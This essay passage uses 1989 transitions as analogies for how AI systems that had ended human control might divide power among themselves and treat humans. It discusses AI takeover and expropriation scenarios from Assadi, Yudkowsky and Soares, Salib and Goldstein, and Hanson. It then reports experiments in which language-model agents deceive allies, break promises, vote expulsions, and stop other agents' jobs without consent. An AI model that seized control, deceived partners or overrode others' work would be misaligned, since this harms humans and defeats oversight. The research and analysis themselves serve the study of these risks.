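| Circumstance | Why property would lose its protection | Why Assadi thinks it unlikely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One AI outgrows everybody else | It needs no partners, and nobody is left to draw a lesson from the theft | It would require very fast self-improvement on a fixed supply of chips |
| AIs coordinate almost perfectly | Property solves a problem they no longer have | Secrets and unreliable promises trouble even rational parties |
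| AIs agree that only AIs can own things | Robbing humans would not threaten any AI | Most natural dividing lines do not lead to war, and alliances could mix humans and AIs |

The chance of one AI outgrowing the rest depends partly on r, a number from a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and gradually fades if it is below 1. Assadi thought it about equally likely that r had recently been above or below 1. But he put the chance of a software explosion at only 5 to 10 percent, because AIs improving themselves that quickly would have to do without new chips or outside data.

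Assadi's reason for doubting an AIs-only rule is weakest in this scenario, because AIs united only by a wish to end human control would probably have no rights. He warns that if humans deny AIs all rights, "AIs against humans" becomes the obvious way to take sides, and he recalls that Haiti's first ruler ordered the killing of the French there in 1804. He told AXRP that the risk of human extinction or enslavement might be 5 to 10 percent if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not. These are guesses, and they cover every route to disaster, not just a revolt that has already succeeded.

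### Rules that leave humans out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this kind of argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They first doubt that there would be several AIs at all, since one might use a breakthrough to dominate the rest. They also count any number of copies as a single AI if the copies do not seriously compete with one another. Salib and Goldstein (2026) likewise note in a law review article, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, that millions of copies with identical goals could act as one decision-maker. In that case, there would be no separate allies who could fall out.

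The main objection of Yudkowsky and Soares applies even if there are many AIs. Two AIs can agree to leave each other's things alone without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans. People who see a farmer take a hen's eggs don't conclude that he steals from his neighbours. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all of the big decisions. Nobody could say when or how the humans living there would take over, but it is easy to predict that they would.

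The online essay *On Owning Galaxies* compares property among AIs to international law. Countries often find it better to respect one another's rights than to fight, and AIs might too, but humans would not be parties to their agreement. The essay adds that AIs that formally respected human property could still persuade people to sign it away.

Assadi had tried to answer the comparison with animals. He argued that humans do not trade with ants because ants cannot understand an offer, whereas humans can. He added that organisations of very different sophistication already live under the same law. Amazon, for example, does not seize the stock of an ice cream seller on a beach. Filan replied that pigs understand, in some sense, that they do not want to die, and people kill them anyway. Assadi said that pigs keep no rule against killing, and that most people have never wondered how future AIs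 might judge them, whereas AIs could not avoid thinking about their successors. Filan's impression, though, was that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat. This counts against Assadi's reply, because these people have thought about stronger minds more than almost anybody.

Whether AIs could divide power peacefully depends largely on whether each could be sure that the exclusion of humans would not later extend to some AIs. Exclusion can stay limited to one group for a long time. White Americans enjoyed secure property for generations while they held Black Americans as slaves. Exclusion can also spread, as it did when Czechoslovakia's screening law threatened dissidents as well as communists. But "collaborator" was a vague category that hostile officials could stretch, and the difference between a human and an AI is much clearer. It would blur only if people copied their own minds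 into computers or if humans and AIs ran many organisations together.

Assadi's historical examples are more reassuring about the risk of total destruction than about the risk of partial loss. He notes that British rule in India left some royal houses with their lands until 1948. The clearest case he knows of rational, total expropriation is Tasmania, where the settlers had an enormous technological advantage and the islanders had no authorities who could negotiate. But he also describes Thomas Jefferson's plan to teach Native Americans modern farming and then take most of the land they no longer needed, partly by pressure. Assadi calls this plan economically rational, though he does not call it just. By his reasoning, then, AIs could take most of what humans own without frightening one another very much.

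### Substitutes for elections, unarmed factions and foreign pressure

The factions of 1990 and 1991 could recover from a defeat, mostly had no troops of their own, and stood to gain from foreign approval. AI systems that had ended human control together would need substitutes for all three conditions to divide power peacefully.

Markets are the most likely substitute for elections. In Assadi's example, an AI that wants only paperclips could work, invest its wages and buy paperclips, and would weigh that against the risks of a revolt. If it lost one contract, it could bid for the next. But a defeated AI might fall further behind as the winner spent its profits on more chips, whereas a defeated party in Poland could recover when voters changed their minds. Voting would also be hard to arrange, because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, an AI can copy itself as easily as a person copies a file,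 so a faction could outvote its rivals by making more copies. The AIs would have to allocate votes by something scarcer, such as chips or electricity, which would favour whoever was already ahead.

#### Strength that changes, and strength that rivals misjudge

No faction in Prague could have destroyed the others. Among AIs, a balance of this kind could disappear quickly. In the earlier invented example, sole control is worth 100 and a fight destroys 20. If two AIs, A and B, are equally likely to win a fight today, each can expect 40 from attacking. If A's chance of winning will rise to 90 percent next year, A will then expect 72 from a fight and have no reason to leave B more than 28. A can promise B half of everything, but B knows that A will later gain by breaking the promise. Ignoring whatever B would gain in the meantime, it does better by attacking now and expecting 40 than by waiting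 for at most 28.

Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed a war on Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power. Foresight Institute's *9. Welcome New Players* applies the same logic to a world with several nuclear-armed militaries, where just the belief that someone is about to gain a dominant AI could set off a first strike. Tengiz Kitovani faced a similar choice in Georgia when the president tried to take away his command. The danger is greater with AI systems, because one could gain a decisive lead by improving or copying itself much faster than a politician could raise an army.

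Rivals can also fight because they disagree about who is stronger. Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide, and a fight would destroy 20 and leave the winner with the rest. If both believe that A would win 70 percent of the time, A expects 56 from a fight and B expects 24, so both do at least as well under any peaceful split that gives A between 56 and 76. If A instead puts its chance at 80 percent while B thinks they are evenly matched, A wants at least 64 and B at least 40. These add up to 104, so no peaceful split satisfies both.

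Elections gave the factions of 1990 a rough measure of their strength. AIs might get a better one by examining each other. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that they could inspect one another's minds for honesty, or redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy. Assadi is more doubtful, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. He told AXRP that he saw more use in simulation. Someone choosing a business partner, for example, would like to simulate that person in a thousand situations to see whether he committed fraud.

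Inspection would help most with the disagreement about strength. It would help less with the changing balance, because B would need to know A's present intentions and also whether A would keep its promises when it could gain by breaking them. A simulation might not reveal this either if A suspected that it was in one.

The AIs might also threaten one another with damaging information, as the communists did with the secret police files. For instance, each might know of a flaw that could be used to disable another. But an AI could end the threat by finding and repairing its own flaw, whereas a dissident who had once informed could not undo it.

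#### Enforcers and successors

Once humans had lost power, no European Community or Council of Europe would be left to reward good behaviour. Rival AIs could try to build a guarantor. Assadi discusses "treaty bots", AIs that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. But one party might hide a back door in the design, and a less capable party might be unable to find it. An enforcer strong enough to punish the strongest AI could also rob them all, much as part of Georgia's National Guard turned on its own government.

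*If Anyone Builds It* suggests that the AIs might build a single successor to pursue a combination of their goals, or even fuse their minds. This could solve the problem of changing strength. A and B could fix their shares while they were still evenly matched, and neither could later exploit faster growth, because neither would exist as a separate power. They would still need to agree on the shares, and each would have to hand over its weapons and computers without the other holding any back. Assadi said he saw no obvious use for merging two minds.

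Such a merger would be peaceful if it worked, but it would differ from the division of a front because the successor's designers would have only one chance to get the bargain right, while Solidarity's heirs could quarrel, lose and join forces again. The merger would also make things worse for humans. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could not propose a trustworthy design or tell a fair proposal from a deceptive one.

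Future AIs might provide some outside pressure, because today's strongest system may later have to live among stronger ones. In Assadi's argument, this prospect restrains the AIs, but it fails to do so if the victors can stop anybody from building new ones. They would have a strong reason to do that after ending human control. Filan raised a related case in which AIs stop improving. Assadi answered that changes in taste and business methods could still make an AI obsolete, but he admitted that this was speculative.

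#### Restraint before victory

Many of the dissidents of 1989 had rejected violence long before they held office. AIs would have to acquire such restraint during training or in earlier dealings with one another. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) doubt that current methods teach it. Developers mostly train and test AI systems on fixed data and fixed scoring systems, so a system trained this way gets little practice with rivals that adapt to its behaviour.

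Their argument also undermines the hope that very intelligent AIs would make peace simply because war is wasteful. Most situations of this kind have several stable outcomes, some much worse than others. Greater ability does not guarantee a good one, and it may even disrupt a working arrangement by helping a system exploit weaknesses faster. Trivedi and colleagues add that an arrangement keeps working only while its members accept it as legitimate. Civic Forum's old leaders accepted Klaus's election as chairman, although many of them hated it. AIs that had just overthrown every existing authority would start with no procedure they accepted as legitimate.

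### Trade and a common law

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, offer the most explicit model of how trade could prevent a war, though its numbers are illustrative. They start with today's law, under which companies own AIs and may delete them at will.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AIs alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs get 5,000, humans get 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs get 0, humans get 5,000 | 3,000 each |

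Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each instead of 3,000. A treaty against attacking would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. The proposed remedy is to let AIs own property, sign contracts and sue. Ordinary trades, such as computing time in return for a vaccine, are small enough for courts to enforce. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking.

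The model is less reassuring than this suggests, because mutual attack is also stable. An AI that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. If the whole series of trades is worth 6,000, an AI should trade only if it puts the chance of an attack below one in two. If the series is worth 10,000, it should keep trading unless it puts that chance above five in six. Larger gains from trade therefore reduce how much trust the AIs need, but that trust has to come from something other than the gains from trade.

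Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if future trades count for less than present ones, their total value has a ceiling, which can exceed 5,000 only if each trade is worth at least 99.94 percent as much as the one before. A trader could meet this condition while discounting the future by about 20 percent a year with one trade a day, but by less than 1 percent with one trade a month. In the model, an attacker also forfeits everything it has earned so far. If it could keep those earnings, only the loss of future trades would discourage an attack.

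There is some evidence that trade calms conflicts between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with one another. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But none of these people could hope to wipe out the other side and take its place in the economy.

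The model covers only AIs of moderate power, which could hurt humanity but only at real risk to themselves. An AI strong enough to defeat humans reliably might need nothing from them. AIs that had ended human control would mostly belong to this stronger group, so the model gives little reason to think humans would be safe after a revolt. It may be more useful for predicting how the AIs would treat one another, although Salib and Goldstein do not use it that way and treat all AIs as a single player. AIs of nearly equal power would have a lot to trade and could lose a lot by fighting. They would still need courts that both sides obeyed, and human courts could no longer fill that role.

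The economist Robin Hanson put more faith in law. In his 2009 Overcoming Bias post *Prefer Law to Values*, he compared the distant future to a country one might retire to. A retiree has few skills to sell and need not share the locals' values, but cares very much whether they obey the law. Hanson argued that humans could have a long and prosperous retirement among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace with humans through the same law they used among themselves.

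Readers raised good objections below the post. One pointed out that engineers who could make robots value obedience to the law could presumably give them other good values too. Another replied that the law would have to include effective ways to stop anyone from centralising power. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, argues that AIs which wanted humans to flourish would be far better than AIs which merely traded with them. A person gains from trading with the world economy, but would gain far more if everyone in it wanted above all to please them. This is a strong argument for giving AIs good values, but it does not help if the attempt fails, which is when Hanson's law would matter most.

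Hanson's proposal depends on robots and humans living under the same rules. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AIs to have one set of rules for each other and another, or none, for humans. Hanson's human retirees are safe only if the robots cannot easily separate the rules for humans from their own.

### What protected the communists, and what could protect humans

The communists of 1989 kept their lives, their property and the right to compete for office, and in Poland and Hungary they won office again within five years. They had bargained while they still commanded the army and police, and in Poland they had secured a block of reserved seats in parliament. They also had skills that the new governments needed. Most importantly, millions of people could still vote for them, and those votes counted under the same law that governed disputes among their opponents.

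Humans who had already lost control would have no army to bargain with. A promise to leave them alone would have the same weakness that Salib and Goldstein find in human promises of basic rights to AIs. Such rights are a gift that leaves the giver worse off, so the other side has reason to doubt that the giver will keep granting them. With the roles reversed, the AIs could not use any land or power stations they left to humans, and humans would become less able to punish a broken promise as the AIs grew stronger.

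Human labour might still be worth something even if AIs did every job better, depending on which resource was scarce. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it may pay people to look after its servers, because doing that work itself would take too much computing time away from finding primes. If it is short of energy, the argument fails, because people need energy to live and the AI would rather keep it.

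Humans might also find allies among the victorious AIs. In Bulgaria, the votes of the small Movement for Rights and Freedoms kept a government in power and later helped bring it down. Two rival AIs of similar strength might likewise compete for human support, and Assadi asks why future coalitions should not mix humans and AIs. But the Bulgarian party had seats that its larger rivals could not simply take. Humans would need something comparable, such as factories or power plants that would be hard to capture intact.

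Humans would find it much harder to win back control than to survive. Solidarity's politicians could let the former communists return to office in 1993 because they expected to go into opposition and run again. An AI that let humans compete for power would have to expect that they might delete it or change its goals if they won, since those threats were the reasons for ending human control. It would have no reason to treat defeat as temporary unless humans could bind themselves not to do either. Even Hanson, the most hopeful of these writers about living under AIs, promises people a comfortable place to watch from but no share in government.

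The Polish example suggests that any protection for humans would have to be in place before they lost control, and that it would be more likely to last if it came from rules the AI systems also needed for protection from each other. The reserved seats were gone after two years. The communists then relied on the general rules about parties, property and elections, which their opponents could not easily abolish because they needed those rules against one another.

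## What AI agents do in experiments with allies, rivals and rules

Researchers cannot yet observe AI systems dividing power, but they can put today's language models into games where players form alliances, vote and break promises. Each player in these experiments is an agent, a program in which a language model reads the state of the game and chooses the next move. The results are good evidence of how particular models behaved under particular rules, but poor evidence of how more capable systems with lasting aims would act, because most of these agents got their aims from a prompt and kept them only until the game ended. Losing had no consequences outside the game in any of the experiments below, where agents could lose only points, chips or a place in a simulation.

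### Games that reward betrayal

Four game theorists, including John Nash, designed the game So Long Sucker in 1950 so that nobody can win without eventually betraying an ally. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, a web report on an independent project, describes 146 games that four models played against one another in January 2026. GPT-OSS 120B won 67 percent of the shortest games and Gemini 3 Flash won 9 percent. In the longest games, Gemini won 70 percent and GPT-OSS won 20 percent. In some games, Gemini offered to keep an ally's chips safe in an "alliance bank", promised to return them, and then declared the bank closed.

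Those percentages come from games in which the players could not talk. *Deception Scales*, a page from the same project, reports that conversation raised Gemini's share of wins from 9 to 35 percent in the shortest games and from 70 to 90 percent in the longest. But the project's totals fit only ten long games with conversation and ten without, so the increase in the longest games may amount to two wins. The page's count of 107 cases in which a model's private notes contradicted its public statements also needs caution, because nine of them belong to GPT-OSS, which never used the private notes.

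When four copies of Gemini played one another in 16 games, the alliance bank disappeared and the players talked constantly about taking turns. The project concludes that Gemini cooperates with equals and exploits the weak. A simpler explanation is that copies of one model tend to make the same suggestions and accept them. Each copy won about a quarter of the games, but this isn't evidence of cooperation, because identical players would win about equally often however they treated one another.

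The project then let people play against three AI opponents. People won 88 percent of the 605 completed games, though they finished only about a tenth of the games they opened. These models showed no sign of siding with one another against the human. When an AI player captured a pile of chips, it targeted another AI 86 percent of the time, compared with the 67 percent expected if it chose at random among its three opponents.

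In Diplomacy, a board game about rival European powers, players negotiate freely and then give their armies orders that don't have to match what they agreed, which makes broken promises easier to count. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) followed one model at a time through eight games each. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 percent of its promises, Kimi K2 broke 51 percent, and the other models fell in between. As models came to dominate the board, they increasingly classed every other player as an enemy.

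A broken promise in Diplomacy may be a blunder, a response to new circumstances or planned deception. *When Agents Lie*, a 2026 conference paper, identified planned deception by having agents write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act. It tested three models in six games of ten rounds. When agents broke their announcements in the conditions with the most deception, they had privately planned to do so over 90 percent of the time. The rate varied with the conditions, so it was not a fixed trait of a model.

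In both games a defeated player has little left to bargain with. In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), by contrast, seven anonymous players confer in private and vote one player out in each of five rounds, and the five eliminated players then choose the winner from the remaining two. A player who betrays too many allies may therefore lose the final vote. Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models but none without the final vote, so we don't know whether it made players more loyal.

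The models did show mild group loyalty in their votes. They were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own developer. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI's models and indistinguishable from chance for Anthropic's. The models did not know who the finalists were, so they may have been responding to a familiar style of argument. AI agents might form factions along such lines, but Murphy cautions that behaviour in a low-stakes game may not carry over when more is at stake.

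### Contracts, reputation and punishment

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested which rules make selfish agents cooperate. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, each instructed to maximise its own points. They played four games in which everybody gains if all cooperate, but each player can gain more by cheating. Every combination of models played three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in total.

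In the simplest game, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A player therefore scores more by cheating, whatever the other does. Without extra rules, every model except the older GPT-4o cheated almost every time.

If the players sign a contract under which a cheat must give the other player 2 points, cheating a cooperative partner earns 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a cheat earns 0 + 2 = 2, more than the 1 from cheating as well, so cooperation is always better. Repeating the game can also make cooperation the better choice, even without a contract. If there is always an 80 percent chance of another round, a player who always cooperates with a cooperative partner can expect 2 / 0.2 = 10 points. A player who cheats from the start, and whose partner cheats in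 every later round, can expect 3 + (0.8 × 1 / 0.2) = 7.

The table gives the average score on a scale from 0 percent (everybody cheats) to 100 percent (everybody cooperates). The last column shows the result of a further calculation in which models with higher scores gradually replaced the others.

| Rule | How it works | Score with all six models | Score after the better models spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
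| None | One round | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | New partners each round, with their past moves on show | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repetition | The same partners, with an 80% chance of another round | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | Agents can let a program with a published plan move for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | Agents pay one another according to their moves | 80% | 100% |

The agents proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on them, which gives some support to the idea that AI systems could write their own rules. But the software then enforced whatever they had agreed, so no agent faced the commitment problem. Repeated play needs no enforcer and most resembles a series of elections. But none of these games let one player eliminate another, as happens in a purge, so a cheated player always survived to retaliate in the next round.

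The score under the reputation rule fell from 32 to 23 percent when agents could also see how their partners' earlier partners had behaved. In theory, both versions of the rule can support full cooperation. But under all the rules, universal cheating is also a possible stable outcome, just as mutual attack remains stable in Salib and Goldstein's model of trade.

Earlier experiments had linked low cooperation to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds, usually in five separate runs. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and could contribute some to a shared pot, which grew by 60 percent before the group divided it equally. Agents also chose between a group that could reward and punish its members and one that could not. Copies of Llama-3.3-70B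 contributed 18.7 tokens on average and almost always joined the group that could reward and punish. Copies of o1-mini, a reasoning model, contributed 5.4 on average and joined that group 28 percent of the time.

In CoopEval, however, models without extended reasoning cheated too. The prompt is one likely reason. Tewolde and colleagues told their agents to maximise their own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave theirs no goal. CoopEval also used newer models, so comparing the two studies does not show whether the prompt or the models explain the difference.

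Punishment seems to work much less well on these agents than on people. In the human experiment that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues copied, people punished more often than they rewarded, but every model did the opposite. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared similar games with and without costly punishment. The option to punish raised people's final payments into the pot by about 12 tokens out of 20, while the agents' payments fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Punished agents were hardly any more likely to punish in the next round. Fear of retaliation would be a weak basis for peace between factions of agents like these.

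### Voting on who must go

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) comes closest to the question of purges, because its agents could pass a law to expel another agent. Five copies of a model fish in a shared lake for up to 12 rounds. Each needs 7 units of fish a round, and one that runs short and has no savings is out permanently. In most versions of the experiment, the agents can propose laws, written as short computer programs, which take effect if a majority approves. A law can limit catches, move savings between agents or permanently remove an agent. Rehm ran every version five times with each of eight models, for a total of 40 runs per version.

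When there was enough fish for everybody, the group reached the end without anyone starving in 52.5 percent of runs without laws and 75 percent of runs with them. The difference could be due to chance, since it is not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it could yield only 28 units a round, enough for four agents.

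| Harshest version of the game | Runs that reached the end without starvation |
| --- | --- |
| No laws | 0% |
| Laws by majority vote | 2.5% |
| One agent makes laws without a vote | 15% |
| Majority vote, with extended reasoning | 27.5% |
| Majority vote, with 100 units in a common treasury | 27.5% |

The last two versions did equally well, with 11 successful groups each. All 11 successful groups with extended reasoning had expelled members, while ten of the 11 with a treasury kept all five agents. Few agents in the treasury version proposed an expulsion. In groups with a single lawmaker, the lawmaker enacted every expulsion proposal it received, and the software prevented the others from expelling it. These groups did not do reliably better than groups that voted.

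Under ordinary majority voting, agents often proposed expulsions but almost never passed them. In the harshest version, 118 proposals showed voters the names of the agents who would be expelled. Those agents supported the proposal 6 percent of the time, and the agents who would stay supported it only 18 percent of the time. Many of the votes against may have been sensible rather than a sign of restraint towards allies, because 91 of the proposals would have expelled two or more agents at once, and removing one would have been enough if the lake was still full.

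A second experiment suggests that the restraint depended on how the ballot presented the choice. Rehm took a law from one of the games that would expel someone and changed only the timing of the expulsion. Voters approved it 8 percent of the time when the ballot named an immediate victim, and 55 percent of the time when the expulsion would come later and the ballot named nobody. They mostly understood what they were voting for, since two-thirds of their written reasons for voting on the delayed version mentioned the expulsion. They approved the delayed law just as readily when they would be the ones expelled. Jan Kavan made a similar mistake in Prague when he voted to give powers to the commission that later named him.

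A sentence in the prompt could matter even more. Facing the worst shortage, agents accepted their own expulsion on 34 percent of ballots. This rose to 91 percent when the prompt mentioned a duty to the community and fell to 2.5 percent when it told them to act in their own interest. Support for expelling another agent fell by 28 points when a note stated that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which the law in front of them provided. It fell by only 10 points when a note stated that the victim would not survive. Rules about procedure therefore restrained these agents, but their choices changed so much with one sentence that we can infer little from them about a system with stable aims of its own.

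### Agents that share work

Agents can also damage one another's interests when nobody has told them to compete. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each user a separate agent and made the agents share a scarce resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The researchers tested up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, in 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each. For comparison, they also had a single coordinator serve all the users.

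With the computing budget, Opus 5's coordinator completed work worth 64 percent of the best possible total. Separate agents reached 30 percent when they could send messages and 7 percent when they could not. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while those running on Opus 5 never did. Another model judged whether the affected agents had consented, and nobody checked its judgments against people's. Runs with these takeovers usually produced more total value, so a designer who looked only at total output might encourage takeovers.

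Adding a leader to direct the separate agents improved the results at every team size. In group orders and bookings, however, the problem was that agents often paid before reading one another's messages, and letting only a leader pay worked no better than rerunning the failed cases. Rerunning fixed 45.5 percent of them for Opus 5, while blocking payment until the agent had read its messages fixed 73.1 percent.

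Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that a team can neglect outsiders even when its members share all their goals. A manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same Claude model, built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch nearly every case and keep costs down, but it was impossible to do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for a single agent's. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the gap for the same model was only 3 points.

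Each condition had about 30 runs, and the researchers tested five Claude models. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software and more likely to treat a problem as somebody else's job. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety, with authority to change anybody's work, and to give the whole team a written safety standard. These teams had no rival factions, so we cannot learn from the results whether agents would betray one another. The results do suggest that AI systems at peace with one another could still harm people simply because none of them has the job of preventing it.
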